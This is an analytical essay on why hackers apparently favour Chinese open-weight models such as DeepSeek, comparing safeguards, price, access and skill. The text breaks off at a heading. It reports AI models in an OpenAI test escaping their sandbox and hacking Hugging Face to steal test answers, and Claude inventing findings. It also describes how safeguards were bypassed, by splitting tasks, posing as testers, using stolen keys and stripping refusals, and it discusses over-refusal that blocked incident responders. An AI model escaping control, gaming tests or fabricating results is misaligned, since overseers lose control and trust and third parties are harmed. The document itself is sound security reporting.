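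By late August, the Taiwanese researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, although it was more capable than DeepSeek and did whatever the testers asked. This is some evidence that weak safeguards alone aren't enough to attract hackers. But Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights only at the end of July, and hackers may have needed more than a month to switch.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said in October that it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises for its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. In principle, this is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the model can suppress refusals fairly easily but has to teach it any skill it never learned.

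The model turned out to be good at hacking anyway. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks and refused none of the tasks. General coding skill may carry over into hacking. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," and by October the best American models were ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so a model at that level would not extend it.

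Z.ai took longer to release GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. When it announced the model in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

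Anthropic sells a competing product, and it has an advantage in this comparison because it can protect Claude with controls on its own servers, which a downloaded model can't have. The figures for GLM-5.3 are still very high, and they fit what CAISI had found with the previous version. But another company makes GLM-5.3, so the figures are better evidence about Chinese open-weight models as a group than about why hackers chose DeepSeek.

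### Bessent and the French freezers

Bessent made his remark about guardrails at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, while referring to an attack on French supermarkets. In October, hackers had raised freezer temperatures in hundreds of stores, spoiling large amounts of food. Bessent put the number of stores at 150. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the attack "probably the worst of all worlds: the Iranians using a Chinese model."

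The French government supports the part about Iran. It had blamed the Revolutionary Guard for the cyberattack three days earlier, and Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said France would seek European sanctions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Vows Tough Response to Freezer Cyberattack Blamed on Iran* (2026). Iran's foreign minister denied the accusation.

The part about a Chinese model rests on Bessent's word. In press accounts of his speech, he didn't name the model or the company behind it, and he offered no public technical evidence. He may have been relying on intelligence he couldn't share, but then nobody outside the government can check the claim.

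The attack as described didn't require AI, because a person could have changed the refrigeration settings by hand. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *美财长发癫：法国冰箱坏了，找中国去*, 2026), the hackers got into internet-connected controllers that let contractors check temperatures remotely, then set off overly long defrost cycles. China's Ministry of State Security had written about the case in October, before anyone brought up Chinese AI. It said the hackers had set equipment to 50°C, and it advised companies to use strong passwords and keep such controls off the open internet. An AI model might have helped find hundreds of exposed controllers, but a stricter model might well have agreed to help too, since a request to search for connected devices sounds harmless.

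China responded mainly through its media. In the Global Times, Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, questioned the basis of the allegation and called for objective evidence and technical analysis. Guancha (观察者网) called the claim groundless and repeated the foreign ministry's general position that China opposes hacking and the spread of false information for political purposes. Neither outlet offered evidence that the attackers had used another model, which would be hard to show because the attack's technical details aren't public.

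Bessent's statement that Chinese models have no guardrails is wrong if taken literally, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. He could fairly have said that their guardrails are weak.

American models have also been involved in hacking. A Wired article republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by agents that escaped their own tests. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) uses one of these incidents to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer. The incidents undermine any suggestion that the danger comes only from China, but they have little bearing on which model a hacker would pick, because no hacker chose the models involved.

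### The House report

Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee. During a seven-month investigation, their staffs obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and also received classified briefings. The investigation was mainly about why American companies use Chinese models, so the report's evidence about hackers is mostly second-hand.

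In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs point to South Korea as a warning. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Citing public reports, the chairs say the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, this is one of the more serious known uses of DeepSeek. Even then, it is unclear whether the attacker chose the model for its weak safeguards, its price, or how well it worked with the tool.

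GLM-5.3 alarms the chairs most. They cite an American developer's finding that it can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That finding matches Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, so it isn't separate confirmation. The chairs also cite the government's judgment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. That assessment is independent, but it concerns the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

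One annex to the report, "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force," covers Z.ai and the branch of the Chinese military responsible for operations in computer networks. Another annex is classified. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. Ties between Z.ai and the military would be a good reason to distrust the company, but they wouldn't explain why hackers use a model from DeepSeek, a different firm.

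The chairs' point that safeguards can be removed cheaply also weakens Li's explanation. If removing them from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars, a state-affiliated group can pay once and give the altered copy to all its operators. It would then have little reason to prefer DeepSeek to a stricter model it could also download, and would probably choose by ability and running cost. Weak safeguards matter more to someone like the Zhuhai operator, who used the models as their makers served them and may not have had the money or patience to retrain one.

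The committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models for their low cost, easy customization and performance close to the best. The Taiwanese researchers had given nearly the same reasons for hackers' choice of models, but had also included weak safeguards.

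## The case that cost, access and skill matter more than safeguards

Most of the advantages that the Taiwanese researchers saw in DeepSeek for hackers have nothing to do with its refusing fewer requests. It would still be cheap, capable and easy to customize if it refused as often as Claude does. Hackers in China can also open an account without disguising their location. On this view, hackers choose a model for its price, capability and convenience, much as a small business would, and skilled hackers treat safeguards as a nuisance they can get around.

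### Chinese hackers on American models

Two Chinese state groups, Slime22 and the group behind the 2025 attacks on some 30 organizations, turned to American models despite their safeguards, which suggests that safeguards don't determine which models such groups use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how the second group got a well-guarded model to carry out its tasks.

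Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The operators had built a program around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the copies were not given the context of the larger attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs.

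Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pattern and speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The percentage measures labor, and the operators still made most of the important decisions, including which targets to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

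Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets, though the victims included large technology companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check all its claims.

The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that several analysts had criticized Anthropic for withholding indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let other security firms look for the same intruder in their own data. Without them, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for both the attribution to China and the 80 to 90 percent figure. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it catches such groups, although admitting that hackers had tricked its model could also hurt its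 reputation. Its next large report included indicators for several groups.

The obvious reply to this case is that Anthropic detected the operators because of their sustained activity. Over the following ten days, the company closed their accounts as it found them, warned victims and informed the authorities. Claude's training had failed to stop the attack, but the controls on Anthropic's servers eventually worked. A group running its own copy of DeepSeek would not have been interrupted in this way.

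Closing a hacker's account hinders him less if he can easily get another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. A stolen key also hides the hacker, because his requests appear to come from the key's owner. Providers' controls slow hackers down, but a determined one can still get weeks of work out of an American model.

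A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. He evidently thought a better model was worth the effort, whatever its safeguards.

Another obstacle is that OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from China, so users there need an intermediary or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propaganda operators who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't tell why they preferred American AI, but it notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that the operators run locally.

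That strategy would make sense even if every model refused the same requests. An intelligence service has good reason not to send its plans to an American company, and a local copy of a model keeps working if such a company closes its service. These motives are hard to separate from the wish to avoid safeguards, because a local copy also frees its user from the provider's controls.

Skill matters too, although its role is changing. Bloomberg's researchers stressed that the hackers they tracked were experienced, whereas Anthropic argues in its September report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." One of the report's examples is a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates and used Claude against about 50 organizations. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and, in a single month,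 more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment.

These students already had some skill, however. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. They knew what to ask for and how to test the answers, just as the operators of GTG-1002 had to know enough to recognize a false success. How much a hacker gets out of a model, and whether he can talk his way past its safeguards, seems to depend more on his skill than on which model he picks.

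### What the models cost

The Taiwanese researchers thought Kimi K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output). In July, according to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens cost $0.87 with DeepSeek V4, $4.40 with GLM-5.2, $15 with Kimi K3 and $50 with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Kimi K3's output tokens cost about 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4's.

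Comparing output prices exaggerates the difference in cost for hackers, because their agents read far more than they write. In one intrusion in the ARTEX campaign, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Most of this was probably repetition, because an agent typically sends the model the whole record of its work so far at every step. The provider charges much less for the part it has already processed and stored.

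The table shows rounded costs if 90 percent of the 1.4 billion tokens were repeats and the agents wrote 10 million tokens. It uses DeepSeek's July list prices for V4 Pro, the higher prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as of early September, and Moonshot AI's list prices for Kimi K3. DeepSeek now charges double at peak hours.

| Model and price | Repeated input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
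| DeepSeek V4 Pro, July | $5 | $61 | $9 | $74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September, off-peak | $28 | $92 | $20 | $140 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September, peak | $55 | $185 | $40 | $280 |
| Kimi K3 | $378 | $420 | $150 | $948 |

In July, Kimi K3 would have cost about 13 times as much as DeepSeek for the same intrusion. By September, it would have cost three to seven times as much. The total depends heavily on the share of tokens read that are repeats, which are charged at a lower rate. If the provider charged full price for every token read, Kimi K3 would cost $4,350.

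None of these sums would stop a state-affiliated group. The startup that CyCraft discovered charged its hacker customers at least $44,500 for its software, enough to pay for more than 40 such intrusions with Kimi K3 at $948 each. Price matters more to a group that attacks many targets. If each of 200 targets took as much reading as this one, it would cost about $190,000 with Kimi K3 and $56,000 with DeepSeek at peak prices. A lone hacker might well decide that the stronger model isn't worth the difference.

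The researchers may have been thinking of hardware. A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, and the number it uses for each token largely determines how much computing each token takes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The smaller of DeepSeek's current models has 284 billion and uses 13 billion, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

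If each parameter takes half a byte, a common degree of compression, Kimi K3's weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes and V4 Flash's about 142. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would therefore need ten chips for its weights alone, and in practice probably sixteen, in two servers of eight, since the model also needs working memory. V4 Flash could run on two chips, so Kimi K3 would probably need eight times as many. V4 Pro, which the operators in Hunt.io's Hong Kong case used, falls between the two.

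A hacker in a small group could plausibly afford two chips, and a state agency could afford 16. Cost is therefore a better explanation for freelancers than for the state-affiliated groups TeamT5 was describing.

Stolen keys weaken the argument further, because they let the criminals in Anthropic's September report use any model the keys covered without paying for it. The company found hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no malicious hacking with Fable or the Mythos models, which it considers much better protected. Price can't explain why these criminals stayed with the older models. Safeguards might, but so might limited access, because Fable and Mythos were new, some of the stolen keys may not have covered them, and the US government had blocked their distribution in June.

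### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A state group can remove an open-weight model's refusals once and share the result, which was the objection to Charles Li's explanation. Most hackers wouldn't have to do this themselves, because people regularly post altered copies of popular open-weight models online. Among downloadable models, differences in refusals should therefore matter less than differences in ability and running cost.

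The argument would be much weaker if developers could make safeguards last. But an attacker can experiment on his own copy of a model for as long as he likes, without the developer seeing. Z.ai spent two extra weeks working on GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's tests showed that its safeguards did not hold up. Even a developer who solved the problem would protect only future models, since hackers could keep using the old ones until a newer model was good enough that they wanted to switch.

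Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and, to measure the effect, compared the model with a similar version trained without this filtering. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and the unfiltered one 90.5 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Filtering therefore doubled the share of failures, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

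The filter reduced the model's ability, but the effect was small compared with the general progress of the models. The filtered version still did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot's comparison also measures only how much ability the filter removed, not how hard it would be to train it back in. Programming and hacking overlap so much that a model with strong general coding skills may need little extra training to regain that ability.

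Testing a model before its release gives the developer a chance to reconsider while the weights are still private, though it doesn't make the safeguards last. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which left little time to change anything.

The test results suggested that Kimi K3 was less capable of cyberattacks than its American rivals. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the best American models averaged 76.2 percent at writing exploits, more than twice Kimi K3's score. In the simulated company network, American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, according to Forkast. But such tests measure a model as it was at release. Hackers can then give it better tools or more training, so the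 results are closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the model can do.

The argument that safeguards can be removed is strong for groups that run their own copies of a model, but it applies much less to people like the Zhuhai operator, who used DeepSeek's own service and so could not alter the model's weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics of strict safeguards also argue that such safeguards hamper people defending against attacks. Their best example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place developers share AI models and data.

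*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts an incident that began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems based on real software flaws. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

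The models had no direct access to the internet and could install software only through an intermediary server running a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to break out, and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test and tried to steal them.

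According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company's servers process data. This let it run commands on one machine, where it gained higher privileges and collected passwords and access keys. Over a weekend it spread to several internal clusters. It eventually reached the database that held the test solutions. Hugging Face shut it out on July 13 and later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions.

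Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch that day, not realizing that its own models were responsible. Their role came to light on July 20, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had found Hugging Face access keys in its own investigation and asked the company to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

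In the days in between, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to go through more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried leading commercial models from providers they did not name. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, the company wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. It helped them finish in hours what would normally take days, and none of the stolen passwords in the logs left the company.

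Critics quickly used the episode to argue against American safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Fortune). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack needs tools that will examine malicious code. Delangue has a business interest in promoting open models, but Hugging Face's requests were in fact blocked. The programmer Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case so far that unequal access to models harms defenders.

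Forlini also wrote that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to detect the attack. But Hugging Face says it detected the intruder with its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, and used GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterward.

Hugging Face was more careful than its supporters, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to set up a model on their own servers before they need one. Another solution is for providers to check who their customers are and relax the safeguards for defenders. OpenAI runs such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. A company that hasn't enrolled by the time hackers break in may have to respond without that access, and this will probably affect small companies most.

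The attack is weak evidence of why hackers choose DeepSeek, since OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. If anything, the blocked requests support Li's view. They show that American safeguards stop people who openly submit attack code, which gives an impatient hacker good reason to go elsewhere.

Safeguards that react to the content of a request may hinder a defender in a hurry more than an attacker with a plan. GTG-1002 had time to divide its work into harmless-looking pieces and invent a cover story, while Hugging Face had to get through thousands of raw attack commands and understand an intruder as fast as possible. Monitoring an account over time partly offsets this imbalance, since the length and intensity of GTG-1002's campaign gave the group away.

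### What would separate the two explanations

DeepSeek is both cheap and permissive, so either quality could explain its popularity. Separating their effects would require a case where one changed while the other stayed the same.

Between July and early September, DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro's output from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. on weekdays in Beijing, so hackers who work office hours there now pay the higher rate. If price were decisive, hackers who use DeepSeek's service should have started switching to cheaper models or working at night. The state group in the ARTEX campaign was still using DeepSeek in late October. This is only slight evidence against price as the main reason, because DeepSeek was still much cheaper than Kimi K3, and a group running its own copy would not have paid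 DeepSeek's prices.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a poor test of how much safeguards matter, even though it might look like a Chinese model that became safer. Moonshot removed some of its hacking knowledge without making it refuse more, and the model is also more capable than its predecessor, so hackers could have several reasons to adopt or avoid it.

A much better test would come if DeepSeek began screening requests and closing hackers' accounts without changing its models or prices. If safeguards matter most, hackers who use its service should switch to another company's model or start running DeepSeek themselves. If cost matters most, they should stay and pretend their work is legitimate, as Slime22 did with Claude. Investigators could compare these hackers with groups that already run their own copies, which the change wouldn't affect, but they would need to recover logs from before and after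 the change.

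## Beijing's answer to the accusations

Chinese officials did not respond to Bloomberg's story about DeepSeek. Neither the foreign ministry nor the embassy in Washington replied to the reporters' questions. The day after the story came out, a Bloomberg reporter asked Lin Jian, a ministry spokesman, about American sanctions on Iran. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 25, 2026*, contains nothing about DeepSeek or hackers.

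Two days later Lin was asked about hacking, but in a different case. The Justice Department and the FBI had seized domains that they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY was using. The NSA (2026) had joined a warning that QTFY was targeting the military and critical infrastructure. According to the ministry's transcript of August 27, 2026, Lin said that China "firmly opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law," and that the American statement lacked evidence. His answer amounts to a general denial of state hacking and has no bearing on whether TeamT5's logs are genuine or whether the groups in them used DeepSeek.

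In June 2025, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior American official as alleging that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, called this a "slander and smear," as Jiang (2025) reported in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*. His denial, even if true, would not contradict TeamT5's account, because hackers can use a downloadable model without its maker's help.

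### "No evidence"

Beijing did respond directly to Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese hackers using Claude Code. When Bloomberg asked about it the day after its release, Lin said he was "not familiar with the specifics" but called it a groundless accusation without evidence, according to the ministry's transcript of November 14, 2025.

Still, Lin had a point about the evidence. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the hackers and had not named the 30 or so targets. A government would have had few details to rebut. The public has not seen TeamT5's logs either, so they are similarly hard to rebut.

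Chinese officials also raise this objection to better-supported accusations, which makes it less persuasive. In January 2025, after the US Treasury had disclosed a theft of documents, The Washington Post reported which targets the hackers had pursued. The Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called the American claim "irrational" and "without any factual basis." The Taipei Times (2025) noted that the embassy did not directly address the specific targets. Lin gave much the same answer about QTFY, although the Americans had seized domains and published an advisory. A government would probably deny espionage whether or not it had ordered any, so these denials are weak evidence of what happened.

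### The charge against the United States

Lin spent much of his August answer accusing the United States, which he called the world's largest "hacking empire." His main example was an alleged attack on the National Time Service Center, which generates and distributes China's standard time. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA had stolen data from the phones of the center's staff in 2022, used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's networks, and tried to get into a key timing system in 2023 and 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post. Lin complained that Washington had never responded.

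The Cyber Security Association of China had made similar accusations in August 2025, two months before the security ministry's post. According to the foreign ministry's remarks of August 4, the association blamed the US government for two sets of attacks and counted more than 600 attacks by foreign state-level groups on important Chinese agencies in 2024. That count covers all foreign groups, not only American ones.

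By March 2026, the dispute had expanded to include AI. Shenzhen TV, a Chinese broadcaster, asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the US Department of War was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had described the plan as a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails." According to the ministry's remarks of March 3, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure since before AI was developed, but she did not address the remark about guardrails.

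Beijing has good reason to object when Washington treats hacking as a Chinese habit, but American attacks on China don't make it less likely that Chinese groups use DeepSeek. The security ministry's accusation about the time center, as posted, would also fail the test that Lin applied to Anthropic.

### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies acknowledge that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a legitimate technique. They object to how the six companies obtained the answers, which have amounted to billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

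According to the agencies, the companies used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around American firms' geographic restrictions. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American firm blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The agencies say this violated the American firms' terms of use.

Even if the charge is true, distillation is different from hacking. A company that distills Claude collects its answers, usually by paying for them under false pretenses, without breaking into Anthropic's computers or taking the model's weights. The hackers TeamT5 described were breaking into other people's systems, and it made no difference to their victims how DeepSeek had trained its model.

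In April, the State Department had already told its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek and other companies, and the Chinese embassy had called the allegations baseless, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The later advisory was far more specific, listing which American models each company had allegedly used.

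Mao Ning replied the next day. She attributed China's progress in AI to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and urged Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China," according to the ministry's transcript of September 9, 2026. The state newspaper China Daily translated "false allegations" as "unfounded accusations" in *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). This is a weaker claim, because an unfounded accusation may still be true. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao did not dispute the allegations against individual companies or the account of how they had routed their requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

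The commerce ministry gave a much fuller answer the same day. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated it as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It said American companies had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and it accused Washington of "smearing a common industry practice as an attack." It described American companies' geographic restrictions as unfair terms and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

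The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because OpenAI published one of the models the agencies say Moonshot distilled, gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. But most of the others were available only through services whose owners had set conditions, whereas Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to build on. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions challenges those conditions but doesn't show that Chinese companies obeyed them.

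In July the ministry had made a more testable argument, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. It said the Americans had ignored how little time passed between the release of American models and Chinese ones, presumably meaning that Chinese companies would not have had time to copy them. This argument might hold for the newest American models, but the agencies also list models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, that had been out for a year or more when Kimi K3 appeared. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies engaged in distillation but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

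Neither ministry mentioned an apparent mistake in the advisory. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 later that year, so the agencies may have the dates wrong rather than the charge.

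### How distillation and hacking became one argument

In their summary of the charges, the agencies don't accuse any of the six companies of hacking. Distillation became linked with hacking partly because American companies had been calling the practice "distillation attacks," and because agencies that normally warn about intruders published the advisory in the form they use for hacking campaigns. On the day it came out, Bessent discussed distillation as a matter of competition, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

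Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in an April memo that distillation can strip away a model's safeguards. If he is right, hackers who use a Chinese model get American abilities without American safeguards.

A distilled model could lack the original's safeguards, because it learns to refuse only if refusals are among the answers it trains on, and a developer who wants a capable model has a strong incentive to remove them. But the developer can train the model to refuse afterward, so weak safeguards are a choice, with or without distillation. Z.ai, one of the accused companies, sells a model that refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

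The advisory offers little evidence that DeepSeek got its hacking ability from American models. The skills it lists for DeepSeek range from legal work to creative writing but don't include hacking. The closest is "agentic functions," which presumably means the skills a model needs to use tools, as DeepSeek did for the Zhuhai hacker.

### Openness and Chinese rules

Beijing presents open AI development as a benefit to every country. Mao said AI "should not be owned by major countries," according to the ministry's transcript of June 5, 2026, and Lin said in August that China's innovation was "not about setting up restrictions or seeking exclusive control." The benefit is real. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to examine its attack logs when American models refused to do so. But openness does not justify letting hackers use a hosted service, because the company can still screen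 requests there.

China requires companies to file generative AI services with the internet regulator in their province, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A national standard that supports this process, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that it is formally voluntary.

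It covers services offered to the public through programming interfaces as well as chat windows, which would include the kind of access the Zhuhai hacker's agent used. Its definition doesn't obviously cover publishing weights for download. According to a note in CSET's translation, the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

For example, the standard's rule on refusals requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. A request for attack code may count as inviting illegal content, but a hacker can make his purpose less obvious by posing as a security tester. The standard also requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of the risks it lists. If a model let through 10 percent of hacking requests at random, a hacker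 would need ten attempts on average to get an answer, and an AI agent can make that many in minutes.

Other Chinese rules are broader. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that calls for the state to "strengthen safety risk monitoring and assessment," as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. A 2025 guide to security incidents in generative AI services lists cyberattacks as a category, according to LexisNexis China, though this may mean attacks on the services rather than attacks that use them. In July 2026, the government introduced rules on AI ethics, AI agents and humanlike AI, which Zhao (2026) describes as a move from broad principles to more detailed requirements.

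A draft law on cybercrime comes closest to a duty to catch hackers. The Ministry of Public Security published the 68-article draft in January 2026, and it includes obligations to prevent cybercrime, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Providers would have to monitor their users and report to the police. Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the bill a significant threat to human rights, with its vague offenses and stricter real-name rules. In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), Nie writes that it would centralize state control over the discovery of software flaws. The government would then know about more flaws that state hackers could use. The legislature had not passed the bill by June, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

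### China as a victim

Beijing has its own reasons to want such hacking stopped. In the session Unit 42 recovered, DeepSeek's agent probed only Chinese systems. Intruders using other AI agents took records from a district government in Beijing. On September 8, the day of the distillation advisory, the American security firm Calif said it had built an AI-assisted tool that could get into personal accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Tencent, which runs WeChat, said it had fixed the flaw after Calif reported it. Mao told reporters she didn't know the specifics but said China stood for "preventing the abuse and malicious use of AI."

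Chinese researchers have been more explicit. In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other scientists in London to draft a statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the AI institute Zhang founded. A month earlier, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, including a chapter on whether China and the United States can contain it.

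Both documents concern non-state actors, which include the Zhuhai hacker but not the groups TeamT5 described. Beijing could act against freelance hackers without admitting anything about its intelligence services.

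## Whether AI doubled the attacks, and who was behind them

TeamT5 claims that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks, but Bloomberg's report of the claim gave no starting figure or period, and Beijing's denials contain nothing that would help to test it. NDTV carried wording that attacks had doubled "since" the groups began using AI, which gives the order of events but doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*, presents AI as the cause, with hackers doubling their attacks "by integrating the AI model DeepSeek into their operations." It also includes independent hackers, although TeamT5's figure covered only state-affiliated groups.

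### What could produce a doubling

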